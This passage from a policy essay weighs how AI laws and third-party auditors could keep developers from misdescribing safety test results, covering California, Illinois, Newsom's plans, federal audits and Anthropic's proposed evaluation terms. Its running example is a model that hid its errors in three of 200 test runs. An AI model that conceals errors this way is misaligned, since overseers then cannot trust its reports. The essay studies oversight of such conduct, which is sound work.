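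The suit could also discourage disclosure. NPR reports that the state drew on OpenAI's own publications, so other developers may conclude that detailed accounts of their failures help prosecutors. The state would answer that it is suing over what OpenAI did and promised before the breach and what it withheld afterwards. A judge could reduce the problem by giving a company credit for prompt and complete disclosure when setting a penalty.

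Other authorities haven't got as far. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers. The EU AI Office has taken no public step beyond requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. As of early December, no developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

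### What outside checkers would add

A regulator with a small staff can't read every log, and an auditor could do some of that work. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a July hearing, describes the requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance, and must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls and lists any conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can see the full report.

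How much audits reduce spin depends on how auditors understand compliance. Suppose a company has published "accurate 98.5% of the time" about the model that hid three errors. An auditor who checks only whether the company summarised its test results will find that it did, while one who checks whether the summary is misleading will want to read the three logs and will find the concealment. The Illinois law largely mirrors California's, so there is a good case for the second approach, but an auditor who wants to be hired again might prefer the first.

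California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up a process for selecting and regulating them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

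Legislators changed SB 813 considerably before passing it. Under an early version, if a certified product injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This protection would have given companies strong reasons both to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. The final law drops it, which makes the law safer but gives developers less reason to volunteer for certification.

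LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom went further on September 18 with an order for new safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, sets out the recommendations that followed. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

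For misalignment findings, the state-set standards matter most. A developer could no longer choose an easy test or set its own pass mark, and an independent tester would see the result before anyone decided how to describe it. The proposals would do less to control wording, since a company could still write a reassuring summary of a test it didn't design. They are also only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide what happens to them.

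The federal government is relying on voluntary audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They made the commitment in an accord signed at the White House in September, which NPR describes as nonbinding. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what those controls must include. A company that picks a weak auditor or misses the deadline will mainly risk embarrassment.

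### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor sees

Auditors who depend on the companies they check tend to be lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors under the usual system often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they checked reduced their pollution.

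An AI law could easily copy the first two changes. A state could assign auditors from AB 1405's registry and pay them from a fee on large developers, similar to the one New York will charge to fund its new office. The third change is harder to copy because two evaluators may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone, while an inspector who measures a chimney twice can expect similar readings.

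Anthropic has proposed fairly demanding terms for outside evaluation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that "go beyond transparency", including mandatory testing by qualified third parties. According to the committee's analysis of SB 813, the company's accompanying framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would publish their own review, saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims. They could publish their concerns as long as they protected trade secrets. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding, which would address the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

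These terms would suit Anthropic, which already publishes long risk reports, better than some of its rivals. They are still good terms, and they go further than the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, whose scope OpenAI limited. The right to publish a disagreement would probably do the most to reduce spin. Even if audits raised the chance of catching a misleading statement from 10% to 50%, California's expected fine would rise only to $500,000, far below the gain in the earlier example. A published sentence such as "we read the three logs and disagree with the company's description" would correct the record even if nobody paid a fine.

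### Cost, secrecy and federal pre-emption

Business groups object that nobody is ready to carry out these audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without common procedures, professional rules or enough resources for complex work. Expense is a weak objection because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must pay, and even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them less than 1% of its revenue. The shortage of qualified people is a better objection, since many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, have worked for them, or hope to. A requirement would create demand for auditors, and Illinois has allowed time for this by starting in 2028. But if a requirement is rushed, auditors who don't know what to look for could issue many reassuring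 certificates.

Companies also argue that disclosure destroys trade secrets. xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is weaker against SB 53, which permits redactions and doesn't require developers to describe their training data. A competitor would gain little from learning that a model hid errors in three of 200 runs. The full logs might be more useful to competitors and to people trying to evade the developer's monitoring. That is a good reason to show the logs to an auditor bound by confidentiality and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

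Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, is the most serious threat to the state rules. Supporters argue that a single national standard would be cheaper to follow and that federal agencies have more expertise. The executive order of December 2025 is aimed at what President Trump considers "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. For now, the states' rules are similar enough that complying with all three shouldn't be much harder than complying with the strictest. For incident reports, California and New York also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state rules, if state officials approve it. According to Davis Polk, no such standard exists yet.

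Pre-emption wouldn't necessarily weaken the checks. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would judge both whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. A federal centre would read the results and could refer cases to the attorney general for enforcement. As written, this is stricter than anything a state has enacted. But the public would see only periodic reports on the combined findings, so they still couldn't find out which company had given a misleading account.
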